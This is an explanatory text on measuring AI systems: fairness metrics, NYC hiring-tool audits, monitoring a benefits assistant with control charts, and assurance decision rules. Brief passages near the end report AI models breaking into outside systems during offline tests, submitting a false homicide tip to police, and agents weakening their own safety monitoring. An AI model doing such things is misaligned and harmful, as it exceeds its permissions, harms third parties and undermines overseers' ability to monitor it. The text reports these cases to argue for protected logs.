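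Chouldechova used this formula to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a program that scores how likely US defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the Florida data that ProPublica used, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so equal precision made some imbalance in the error rates unavoidable.

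Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for scores. They wanted calibration within groups and two kinds of balance: the same average score in both groups for people who have the property in question, and the same average for people who don't. In the office's case, let *y* be the average score of overpaid claims and *x* the average score of the rest. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

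(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, or *x* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (1 − *y*)

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, this can hold only when *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, which is perfect prediction. Approximately meeting all three conditions likewise requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The theorem applies to scores from any source, so replacing the program with caseworkers would not help.

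### Responding to the conflict

The office can choose a metric by looking at how each kind of mistake affects people. For overpayments, the worst mistake is probably stopping the payments of someone who owes nothing, which favours equal false positive rates. For the program that looks for families in hardship, a missed case is worse than a false alarm, so equal false negative rates matter more.

Chouldechova shows how to convert a gap in error rates into a gap in harm. If defendants rated high-risk get the longest permitted sentence and those rated low-risk get the shortest, the gap in average sentence between two groups of non-reoffenders is the difference between those two sentences multiplied by the difference in the groups' false positive rates. By the same calculation, if a flag stops payments for six weeks, younger claimants who owe nothing lose an average of 1.2 weeks of payments (20%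 of six) and older ones lose 0.3 weeks (5% of six).

However, exact equality can be a bad goal. The office could match the error rates by wrongly flagging another 120 older claimants at random. Both false positive rates would be 20%, but 120 people would lose payments with no benefit to anyone under 30. If the office instead cut younger claimants' false positive rate to 5% and kept precision at 80%, it would miss 80% of their overpayments. Similarly, equalising COMPAS's false positive rates at equal precision would have meant raising the false negative rate for Black defendants to around 70%.

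In at least some cases, Chouldechova prefers to let precision differ between groups, since even small differences allow a much wider range of error rates. One way to do this is to use a different cut-off for each group. The office would then treat two claimants with the same score differently because of their age, which some people would call unfair and some laws may forbid.

The base rates may also be wrong. COMPAS's records show who was arrested again, not who committed another crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures in which police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people recorded as not reoffending probably did. If police catch a larger share of offenders in one group, its recorded base rate will be too high relative to the other's. The benefits office would have this problem if it relied on old case files. If 40% of claims in both groups were overpaid,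 but investigators had found every case among younger claimants and only half among older ones, the files would show base rates of 40% and 20%. The conflict between metrics would then partly result from where investigators had looked.

### Disputes about values and disputes about proxies

Jacobs and Wallach argue that many disputes about fairness metrics are really disputes about what fairness means. For example, ProPublica cared whether Black and white defendants suffered comparable errors, while Northpointe cared whether a score meant the same thing for both groups. More data would not have settled their disagreement, which was not about how to calculate anything. Jacobs and Wallach object to conducting such disputes in mathematical terms because that makes it harder for the people a system affects to take part.

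Whether arrests are a good proxy for crime is a different kind of question, because evidence bears on it directly. Jacobs and Wallach give a similar example from US healthcare, where programs chose patients for extra care by predicting their future costs. Black patients had lower past costs than other patients with the same needs because they had less access to care, and only 18% of the patients selected by one program were Black. Equalising error rates would not have exposed this problem if evaluators had also used costs to decide which selections were errors.

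Another of their examples is the UK's Universal Credit system, which added up the wages that claimants received in a month-long period. Someone who received a monthly wage of £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and the system would cut their benefit. If the benefits office calculated income this way, it would record overpayments that had never happened, mostly for people with irregular paydays. If many of those people were under 30, the 50% base rate would be partly a result of the office's own miscalculation.

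The two kinds of dispute overlap somewhat, as Jacobs and Wallach acknowledge, because choosing a proxy also involves values. An office that uses old case files because they are cheap has accepted that the resulting errors will harm someone, even if it never discussed who.

### Missing data and small groups

Most group metrics require the office to know who belongs to which group, and many claimants leave questions about ethnicity blank. Suppose specialists mark 2,000 of the assistant's answers. They find errors in 10% of the 1,000 answers to group A, 10% of the 500 to group B, and 16% of the 500 to people who didn't state their group. If everyone who didn't state a group belongs to B, the error rates are 10% for A and 13% for B. If they all belong to A, the rates are 12% for A and 10% for B. The office can't tell which group has the higher error rate, or whether the rates differ.

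Guessing ethnicity from names would fill the gaps, but Jacobs and Wallach warn that such guesses can themselves cause harm, and they prefer people's own descriptions. At the least, the office should publish the number of people whose ethnicity is unknown and their share of the errors. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) proposes nine such disclosures, after describing audits in which the published rate and another figure the auditors had already calculated supported opposite conclusions.

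Even with complete data, the office needs a large sample to compare groups. The formula for comparing two versions of the assistant also works here, with *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) as the variance, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two groups' error shares. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error shares of 10% and 12%, the office would need about 3,800 answers from each group. If a group sends 5% of the questions, it sends 2,500 a month, so collecting 3,800 would take more than six weeks. With a simple random sample, the office would have to mark about 43,000 answers to include enough from that group, compared with 7,600 if it drew a separate sample from each group.

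Combining characteristics makes the groups smaller still. Two sexes, six ethnic groups, four age bands and two disability categories produce 96 combinations. The office can't safely skip these combinations, because comparing one characteristic at a time may hide a problem. Suppose the error rate is 5% for young men and older women and 15% for young women and older men. If the four groups are the same size, the error rate is 10% for men, for women, for young people and for older people.

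With 96 comparisons, the office should expect about five false alarms even if the assistant treats everyone equally. Partial pooling helps reduce false alarms but could hide a real problem in a very small group. Reading 30 of that group's answers closely may be more useful than estimating a rate from them.

### Fairness in generated text

The assistant writes answers instead of accepting or rejecting people, so there may be no selection rate to compare. Testers can instead send it the same question under different identities and compare the replies. *Position: Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (2026) recommends measuring differences in refusals, tone, toxicity and the words used to describe people, with several paraphrases of each prompt. The office should also measure the share of replies with material errors, which probably matters more to claimants than tone.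 For agents, *AgentFairBench* also measures whether the agent requires more evidence about some groups or gives them lower scores even when the final decision is the same.

Swapping identities tests fairness only if the answer should stay the same. When a deaf claimant asks how to attend a telephone interview, the assistant should suggest an alternative, not give the same reply it would give a hearing person. Yet Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* and found that 32 were based on treating all groups alike.

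Wang and colleagues built eight tests of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each, half of which call for a distinction between groups. One such question is about a shop that bans headwear at work. US law may require it to make an exception for a hijab, but not for a baseball cap. Two metrics summarise the answers:

- Difference awareness is the share of the questions calling for a distinction on which the model makes the right one.
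- Contextual awareness is the number of those right distinctions, divided by that number plus the number of distinctions the model makes where it should make none.

Difference awareness works roughly like recall, and contextual awareness roughly like precision. A model that always picked the right group when a distinction was needed, but also picked a group in every other question, would score 1 for difference awareness and 0.5 for contextual awareness.

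In late 2024, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 on two older fairness benchmarks but seldom above 0.75 on the new tests. Telling models to avoid bias lowered their difference awareness in nearly every case. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would then say neither sex was. An office that added "treat everyone the same" to its assistant's instructions might therefore get worse answers about disability or maternity.

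In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including the more recent GPT-5.6-Luna, on four of the eight tests. They think models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is a simpler rule. They had each model first decide whether group membership should matter and then answer. This method gave the best difference awareness in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and test.

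Part of that improvement may come from a new shortcut. Llama-3-8B classified group membership as relevant in at least 98.9% of the questions on every test, when the correct figure was 50%. Difference awareness does not penalise this. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They also found that telling models correctly whether group membership mattered made little difference to their final answers on two of the four tests.

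These four tests also depend on value judgments. One treats it as correct to make a greater effort to recruit Black Americans into desirable jobs where they are underrepresented. Someone who opposes affirmative action could reasonably see a low score on this test as a good result. Wang and colleagues let users choose the tests that fit their purpose and values, and generally advise against averaging the scores.

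The test questions may be faulty too. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) found unrepresentative samples and flaws introduced by labelling in many widely used datasets. Prominent audits also have limited coverage because they concentrate on high-stakes decisions. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) therefore also samples everyday activities, and examines whether the largest disparities are the ones people most want fixed.

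### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City has made one fairness metric compulsory. Local Law 144 covers automated employment decision tools (AEDTs), software that substantially helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, according to its *AEDT FAQ*. An independent auditor must test the tool every year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

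The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines the impact ratio as a category's selection rate divided by that of the most favoured category. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US federal employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. Local Law 144 has no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

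The impact ratio is practical because auditors can calculate it without knowing how well applicants would have done the job, which can't be observed for those who were rejected. But because it leaves out job performance, the ratio doesn't show whether the tool assesses applicants properly. With enough applicants, even a tool that picked at random would have ratios close to 1. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, call the metric limited and misleading on its own. They have a commercial interest in this criticism, since they sell auditing software that measures more than the law requires, but it still holds.

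When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each category that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) argues that this misses differences elsewhere in the distribution. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, but men have the 20 highest scores. The shares are equal, so the impact ratio is 1, but an employer who interviews the top 20 will interview no women.

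Small categories also make the ratios noisy. If 20 categories of 50 applicants all had a true selection rate of 50%, chance alone would typically spread the observed rates from about 37% to 63%, and the ratio of the lowest rate to the highest would be around 0.58. Auditors may therefore leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. As Galdon Clavell and González Sendino point out, this can exclude Native Americans and Pacific Islanders, whom the law is also supposed to protect. Publishing the ratios with confidence intervals would show how noisy they are without excluding anyone.

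The published ratios look good. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, as a job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8, and the reports omitted another 20% of ratios because the categories were too small.

Those figures probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are. In interviews for a companion study, people who worked in auditing said that many of the tools on the market, if not most, break the four-fifths rule. Some had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. An employer that publishes a low ratio may give evidence to anyone who wants to sue it under federal law.

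Employers also decide whether the law applies to them. Two companies can use the same tool, but only the one that gives the tool's score enough weight has to publish an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply. A missing report could therefore mean that an employer has no such tool, considers itself exempt or is breaking the law, and outsiders can't tell which. *Null Compliance* is named for this situation.

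The reports that do appear are hard to compare. Employers may use data from any place or period, according to Galdon Clavell and González Sendino. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules do not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process. A tool might rank men and women equally, but the managers who read its rankings might still favor one sex.

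Enforcement was also weak. The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", as the law firm DLA Piper reports in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% never reached DCWP.

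DCWP agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, which include interviewing employers and watching demonstrations of their tools. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino also want regulators to run a small share of the audited systems themselves. That would help show whether the data behind a published ratio came from the system the employer actually uses.

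## Measuring a system in use

Even an audit of the right system describes it only as it was at the time of the audit. Suppose the benefits office tests its assistant in January and finds material errors in 10% of its answers. Payment rates change in April, so an answer that was right in January may now be wrong. A new benefit brings in claimants who ask questions the test didn't include. The supplier replaces the underlying model, perhaps without telling the office, and the web page where the assistant looks up appeal forms moves to another address.

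Users' behaviour also changes. A claimant who has had ten good answers may stop checking new ones against the official letter, so the same error rate can do more harm than it did in the first week.

Drift is change over time in a system's inputs, behaviour or surroundings that alters its performance. The office can't detect drift from the January figure, so it has to keep measuring.

### What practitioners told NIST

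NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026, collects the difficulties that people have with measuring a system in use. Rao and colleagues drew them from 87 papers and from three workshops held in April and May 2025 with federal staff, outside experts and members of NIST's AI Consortium. They put the total attendance at over 250, though their figures for the three workshops add up to 216. They sorted the comments and the excerpts from papers into six categories of monitoring. The quantities in this table are examples for the benefits office and don't come from NIST.

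| Category | A quantity the office could measure | Main gaps and barriers that NIST found |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Share of answers with a material error each week | Setting baselines and thresholds; a lack of reliable reference answers; detecting drift |
| Operational | Share of questions that get no reply within 30 seconds | Logs scattered across many machines; costs beyond computing, such as staff time |
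| Human factors | Share of claimants who phone about the same question within a week | Little research on how people and AI systems affect each other; little knowledge of who the users are and what they want |
| Security | Attempts to obtain another claimant's details per 10,000 conversations, and the share that succeed | Detecting deceptive behaviour by the system |
| Compliance | Share of conversations in which the claimant saw a required notice about AI | Little tracking of breaches of the terms of service; complicated and changing rules |
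| Large-scale impacts | Share of eligible households that claim a benefit | A lack of measures of benefit to people; harms that incident logs don't capture |

Operational figures are the easiest to get because servers already record response times, whereas measuring the error share takes hours of specialists' time. Workshop participants mentioned the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data are easy to find. An office that measures only what is easy to record will know its response times but not how many claimants got a wrong deadline.

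The report catalogues what practitioners and researchers find hard. It doesn't estimate how common each problem is or test remedies. Workshop participants put relatively more emphasis on human factors than the papers did, and the papers gave more space to security. Rao and colleagues suggest that human factors may therefore be underexplored. This is plausible, though different participants might have changed the balance. They leave open how often to measure. For the benefits office, that depends on how quickly a rise in errors would hurt claimants and how many answers its specialists can mark.

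### What to log and which answers to read

The log has to hold enough for a specialist to judge an answer later and for an engineer to find the cause of a mistake. For each answer, the office should record the question, the reply, the time, the versions of the model, its instructions and its documents, every use of a tool with its result, and whether the assistant passed the question to staff. Complaints, appeals and corrected payments come later and usually sit in other systems, so every record needs an identifier that links it to the conversation. Otherwise the office may know that a claimant got the wrong amount but not whether the assistant read an old document or a lookup failed.

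The assistant gives 50,000 answers a month, or about 11,500 a week. A program can draw a random sample by giving each of the week's answers a random number and picking the 200 with the lowest numbers, so that every answer has the same 1.7% chance of selection. People who write at the weekend may ask different things, so the first 200 answers on Monday may not represent the whole week, though they would be easier to collect. Asking claimants to rate answers is no substitute for a random sample either, because people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy, as one workshop participant warned.

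The office will also want to read answers that look risky, such as those where the claimant complained or mentioned a violent partner. It can do so without distorting the error share if it sorts the answers by a rule that it fixed beforehand, draws at random within each group, and weights each group by its real size:

error share = (*N*₁*p*₁ + *N*₂*p*₂) / (*N*₁ + *N*₂)

Here *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the numbers of risky and other answers in the week, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of errors that specialists find in the two samples. Suppose 500 answers are risky and 11,000 are not. Specialists mark 100 of the risky answers and find 40 errors, then mark 200 of the others and find 16. Pooling the samples would give 56 errors in 300 answers, or 18.7%. The weighted figure is (500 × 0.40 + 11,000 × 0.08) / 11,500, or 9.4%.

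The standard error is about 1.8 points, slightly larger than the 1.7 points that 300 answers chosen purely at random would give, but the specialists find 56 errors to correct instead of about 28. If a specialist notices an odd answer while browsing, the office should correct it but leave it out of the calculation, because its chance of selection is unknown. If an AI grader marks the answers, the office must also adjust the calculation for the grader's mistakes.

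### When the truth arrives months later

Some errors become known only when a tribunal decides an appeal or an auditor recalculates a payment. One paper in NIST's review says correct labels for live data are often delayed, costly or unavailable, and calls for methods that need fewer of them.

The office should assign each error to the month the assistant gave the answer, not the month somebody discovered the error. If it counts by discovery date, a fault in April may look like a problem in October. However, counting by answer date always makes the latest months look best, because their errors haven't been discovered yet.

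The office can use past delays to estimate how many corrections are still to come. Suppose that in the past, 30% of the payment corrections caused by wrong answers arrived within two months. If June's answers have led to 12 corrections after two months, the office should expect about 12/0.3, or 40, in total. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 12 cases, and the 95% interval from chance alone is about 21 to 70. The method also fails if the delays change, for instance because the tribunal hires more judges.

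Until the tribunal decides, the office can use its specialists' verdicts in place of the final outcome. When the decisions arrive, the office can compare them with the verdicts to see whether its specialists have been too lenient. The decisions take months, but they are one of the few checks on the weekly figure from outside the office.

### What privacy leaves unread

Claimants tell the assistant about illnesses, debts and violence at home. Deleting their names may not hide who they are, because times and details of what they did can identify them. Rao and colleagues also cite legal limits on sharing logs that contain personal data, and a trade-off between protecting privacy and seeing enough detail to learn anything.

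The office can remove names and addresses automatically, let only a few specialists read conversations, and delete the text after a fixed period. Each precaution can make measurement harder. Without a date of birth, a specialist can't tell whether the claimant had reached pension age, so the program that removes the date should replace it with the claimant's age. If the office deletes all text after 30 days, it will have nothing to examine when an appeal succeeds six months later. It could delete the conversation but keep the verdict, the software versions and the rule concerned.

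Letting people opt out can bias the result. Suppose 30% of claimants refuse to have their conversations read, and 15% of the answers they receive contain errors, compared with 8% for everyone else. If both groups ask the same number of questions per person, the true error rate is 10.1%, but the specialists will report 8%. A larger sample would not correct this. The office could look for signs of this bias without reading the refusers' conversations, by comparing how often people in each group later appeal or have their payments corrected.

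### When the questions change

A program can count the topics of all 11,500 questions every week without waiting for anyone to mark an answer. The population stability index (PSI), long used in credit scoring, summarises how far the mix has moved from a baseline:

PSI = Σ (*a_i* − *b_i*) × ln(*a_i* / *b_i*)

For each category *i*, *b_i* is its share in the baseline period and *a_i* is its share now. If a category's share hasn't changed, its term is zero. If it has, both factors in the term have the same sign, so the change adds to the total. By convention, analysts treat a total below 0.1 as a small change and one above 0.25 as a large one.

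| Topic | Baseline share | Share now | Contribution to PSI | Error share in both periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 60% | 40% | 0.08 | 11% |
| Disability | 30% | 30% | 0 | 10% |
| Payment dates | 10% | 30% | 0.22 | 4% |

In this invented case the PSI is 0.30, which is a large change. Yet the overall error rate has fallen from 10% to 8.6%, because more people are asking about payment dates and the assistant handles those questions well. Many engineers would still call this "data drift".

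The reverse can happen in April. Claimants ask the same questions as in March, so the PSI stays near zero, but the payment rates have changed and the assistant still quotes the old ones. The PSI measures only changes in the questions, so it doesn't reflect the change in the correct answers.

An index based on topics can't detect a change in the language claimants write in. Too many categories make the index noisy. With *B* categories and a sample of *n* questions, chance alone adds about (*B* − 1)/*n* to the PSI when the baseline is much larger than the sample. For 20 topics and the 200 answers that specialists read, that is 0.095, almost enough to count as a real change. For the whole week's questions it is under 0.002, so the office should calculate the PSI from all of them. It should also merge very rare topics, because the formula is undefined if a share is zero.

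A high PSI is best treated as a reason to read more answers on the topics that have grown, but it can't replace the error share.

### Control charts

Error shares vary by chance, and an office that investigated every rise would soon give up investigating them. A control chart plots the weekly value against limits that it should rarely cross unless something has changed. With 200 answers a week and a baseline of 10%, the standard error is √(0.10 × 0.90 / 200), or 2.12 percentage points. The usual upper limit is three standard errors ("three sigma") above the baseline, which puts the limit at 16.4%, so the office investigates if specialists find 33 or more errors in a week.

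While the true share stays at 10%, the count reaches 33 by chance about once in 340 weeks, or six and a half years. But the chart is slow to show a moderate decline. If the true share rises to 14%, specialists will find an average of 28 errors a week, and the count will reach 33 in only about one week in six. The average wait for an alarm is 5.6 weeks, and there is a 21% chance of going eight weeks without one. In each of those weeks, the assistant gives about 460 more wrong answers than before.

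The weakness is that the chart treats each week separately, so four fairly bad weeks in a row count for nothing. A cumulative-sum chart adds them up. The office picks a reference value halfway between the 20 errors it expects at 10% and the 28 it expects at 14%, and each week updates a running total:

*S_t* = max(0, *S*_(*t*−1) + *x_t* − 24)

where *x_t* is the number of errors in week *t*. The total can't fall below zero, so a long run of good weeks doesn't build up credit that would hide later bad ones. Suppose the office sets the alarm at 11, and four weeks bring 26, 29, 25 and 31 errors. The total goes from 2 to 7, 8 and then 15, which triggers the alarm in the fourth week, although no single week came near 16.4%.

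The table compares this chart with others, assuming that the total is at zero when the rise begins.

| Rule for an alarm | False alarms while the share is 10% | Average wait after a rise to 14% |
|---|---|---|
| One week above 16.4% (three sigma) | One in about 340 weeks | 5.6 weeks |
| One week above 14.2% (two sigma) | One in about 37 weeks | 2.2 weeks |
| Cumulative sum reaches 11 | One in about 330 weeks | 3.4 weeks |
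| Cumulative sum reaches 6 | One in about 44 weeks | 2.2 weeks |

With an alarm at 11, the cumulative sum adds almost no false alarms and detects the problem about two weeks sooner, which avoids roughly 1,000 wrong answers. Lowering the alarm to 6 saves about another week, but the office would then investigate a false alarm about every ten months. At that setting, the cumulative sum is hardly better than an ordinary chart with two-sigma limits. Any of these rules would almost certainly detect a sudden jump to 25% in the first week.

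All these figures depend on the baseline. If the true share had been 12% all along and the January test happened to give 10%, the three-sigma chart would raise an alarm about one week in 27 even though nothing had changed. Twenty weeks of live answers would give a baseline with a standard error of about half a percentage point, which is safer than relying on a single test before launch.

An alarm also doesn't identify the cause. The office should check whether a new specialist has joined the marking team or the mix of topics has changed before it attributes the alarm to the assistant. After a deliberate update, the office should restart the running total and work out a new baseline, unless the old one is the standard the update has to meet.

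### What incident counts leave out

Because a weekly sample will miss most of the rare, dangerous answers, organisations also count incidents. An incident count includes only the events that somebody noticed and reported, so it can rise even when fewer incidents happen. Suppose 20 incidents happen in one quarter and people report five of them. The office then adds a complaint button, and in the next quarter 10 incidents happen and people report six.

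Counts from different organisations are even harder to compare. According to Rao and colleagues, public incident databases each use their own criteria, and one workshop participant complained that the incidents recorded depend heavily on news coverage. Companies have few incentives to report their own incidents. Counts also miss some harm because no individual has anything to report, as would happen if the assistant made thousands of claimants slightly less likely to apply for a supplement.

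A count of incidents depends on which records are searched. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic reported three cases in July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January, which staff came across in August while preparing material for METR.

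Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. A first stage picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring but limited evidence that there were no others, because a method that detects only half of all incidents would still have a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four known ones, and the unknown ones may be harder to spot. The benefits office could test its own search by planting 50 invented harmful answers in a copy of the log and counting how many the search finds.

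### Detection delay

An organisation can measure how long each incident went unnoticed, as well as counting incidents. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic had told the model to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit filling in forms.

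Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), so the detection delay was 72 days. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, nine days later. The tip had gone to spam and never reached an investigator, but the police still called the delay "unacceptable".

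Recording the two periods separately is useful because they have different remedies. Better log searches would shorten the 72 days, while the nine days depend on how quickly a company decides to tell people. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the tip among several cases with "minimal real-world impact", but the delay would have been just as long if the tip had led detectives to investigate an innocent person.

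The average delay in detecting incidents can mislead because it includes only the incidents that somebody eventually found. If an office has used an assistant for three months, no known delay can be longer than three months, however bad the monitoring is. If the office then searches its old logs properly, it will find older incidents and its average delay will rise, even though its monitoring has improved. The office should therefore publish the number of incidents and the period it searched alongside the average.

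Claimants need the office to find a mistake in time to fix it. If they have a month to appeal, the office can still help someone who got a wrong deadline when it finds the error after ten days, but perhaps not after forty. The share of known errors that the office found while the claimant could still act is probably a more useful target than the average delay.

These figures can't be trusted if the system can alter the records behind them. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring during routine coding work. An organisation therefore has to protect its instruments from the systems they measure. At the benefits office, that means keeping the log where the assistant can add entries but can't edit or delete them, or turn off the logging.

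## Using measured values as evidence in assurance

Even with a trustworthy log, the benefits office has to decide whether to keep the assistant running. Suppose the office allows material errors in at most 12% of answers, and its test of 400 answers found them in 10%, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. The true share may still be above 12%, so the office has to decide how far below the limit the measured share must be.

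### Decision rules and guard bands

A decision rule specifies in advance how a measured value and its uncertainty lead to a pass or a fail. The term comes from ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing and calibration laboratories. As quoted in *Decision Rule Guidance* (2024), the standard defines it as a rule describing how a laboratory accounts for measurement uncertainty when it states that something meets a requirement.

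Suppose the assistant passes only if the office can be 95% confident that the true error share is no more than 12%. Only a high error share would fail the assistant, so the office puts the whole 5% risk on the upper side and uses 1.645 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96. The upper bound is 10% + 1.645 × 1.5%, or about 12.5%. This is above the 12% limit, so the office has not shown that the assistant complies.

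It hasn't shown noncompliance either. If the office had no earlier reason to expect one error share over another, it could put the chance of compliance at about 91%. A manager might accept that probability, but not after writing a rule that requires 95%.

The office can also work backwards from the 12% requirement. To pass, the measured share could be at most 12 − 1.645 × 1.5, or about 9.5%, which means 38 errors or fewer in 400 answers. The 2.5 points between this acceptance limit and the requirement are a guard band. The standard reference on guard bands is JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), usually known as JCGM 106.

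A guard band allows only for the sources of error included in its standard error. The 1.5 points include sampling error from the choice of independent questions, but no other source. With the 2.6 points from the office's full uncertainty budget, the upper bound would be 14.3% and the acceptance limit 7.7%. An organisation that counts only sampling error therefore makes its own test easier to pass, perhaps without noticing.

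Marking more answers reduces the sampling error. With 1,600 independent answers, the acceptance limit based on sampling error alone rises to 10.8%. But the office has to choose the number of answers before it starts marking. If the assistant narrowly fails on 400 answers and the office marks another 200 and checks again, the assistant gets two chances to pass by luck.

### Who bears the risk under each rule

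The guide, also published as ISO/IEC Guide 98-4 (ISO/IEC, 2012), defines the consumer's risk as the risk of accepting something that breaks the requirement, and the producer's risk as the risk of rejecting something that meets it. A decision rule divides the risk of a mistake between consumer and producer. The table shows the chance that the assistant passes a test of 400 independent answers under three rules.

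| True error share | Pass at 9.5% or less (guarded acceptance) | Pass at 12% or less (simple acceptance) | Pass at 14.5% or less (guarded rejection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 88% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 92% | over 99% |
| 12% | 7% | 54% | 94% |
| 14% | under 1% | 14% | 65% |

Under guarded acceptance, the supplier bears most of the risk, because an assistant with a true share of 10% fails more often than it passes. Guarded rejection puts the risk on claimants, since an assistant that breaks the requirement by two points will usually pass. Simple acceptance is also known as a shared-risk rule because near the limit the two sides have roughly even odds. (The 7% in the table is slightly more than the intended 5% because the standard error is a little larger at a true share of 12% than at 10%.)

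Simple acceptance is common in product testing. TÜV Rheinland's *Decision Rule* makes it the company's default unless a standard requires or a customer requests something else. Under this default, the test report omits the measurement uncertainty. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, is stricter. Its *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023) argues that simple acceptance criteria cannot define a valid decision rule on their own.

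If specialists mark only 25 answers, an assistant with a true error rate of 20% has a 23% chance of making three or fewer errors and passing. If they mark 400, it would almost never pass. A supplier who is allowed to choose the size of the test therefore has a reason to choose a small one, unless the rule also limits the uncertainty.

For a new assistant, guarded acceptance is probably the right choice, because claimants can't check the answers and didn't agree to take the risk. But if people already rely on an assistant and the alternative is an hour on the phone, the office might reasonably want good evidence that the error share is above 12% before taking the assistant down.

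### An assurance case for the assistant

A pass on one measured quantity doesn't show that the whole service is acceptable. An assurance case sets out the rest of the reasoning. It states a claim, gives an argument that breaks the claim into smaller ones, and attaches evidence to each. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long used a version called a safety case.

The benefits office might claim that it can let the assistant answer claimants' questions for the next three months. It would argue that errors are rare enough, that staff will notice if they become more common, and that some other safeguard protects against the most serious mistakes.

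| Supporting claim | Evidence | What the link rests on |
|---|---|---|
| At most 12% of answers contain a material error | 40 errors in 400 marked answers | Measurement; not yet shown |
| Specialists recognise material errors | Double marking; later tribunal decisions | Measurement of agreement; judgement that they read the rules correctly |
| The marked answers resemble those of the next three months | Topic counts from the test and the log | Measurement of the past; judgement about the future |
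| 12% is low enough | Human advisers' error share; claimants' views | Measurement of the advisers; judgement about what is acceptable |
| Staff will notice a rise in errors and act on it | False-alarm rate and average delay of the control chart | Calculation from measured values; judgement that staff will act |
| The worst mistakes have other safeguards | Caseworkers phone before changing an address | Judgement, unless the office tests the safeguard |

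The first row has the most precise evidence, but it fails. The office could mark more answers, improve the assistant and measure it again, or make a narrower claim, such as that the assistant may answer questions about payment dates. Fixing the first row would not change the other rows.

The argument depends on all six supporting claims. If each had a 95% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all six being true would be about 74%. This figure is better used as a warning than as a calculation, because nobody can measure the chance that the office has thought of every serious danger.

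People who write an assurance case usually want it to succeed. In his 2009 review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft, in which 14 people died, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed the plane was safe anyway. The office could assign someone outside the project to challenge each row, for example by asking whether caseworkers really do phone when they are busy.

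### What the rules ask for

Several official documents ask for measurements that could go into such a case.

| Document | What it asks | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15 of the EU AI Act | High-risk systems must be appropriately accurate; providers must declare the accuracy level and metric in the instructions for use | Law, but postponed. The original date was 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed on 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
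| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Evaluations of the most capable models must be valid and reproducible | Published in July 2025; voluntary, though the Commission's powers to enforce the legal duties behind it began in August 2026 |
| Measure function of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Document test sets, metrics and tools; test under conditions like those of use; record the risks that nobody can measure | Published in January 2023; voluntary |
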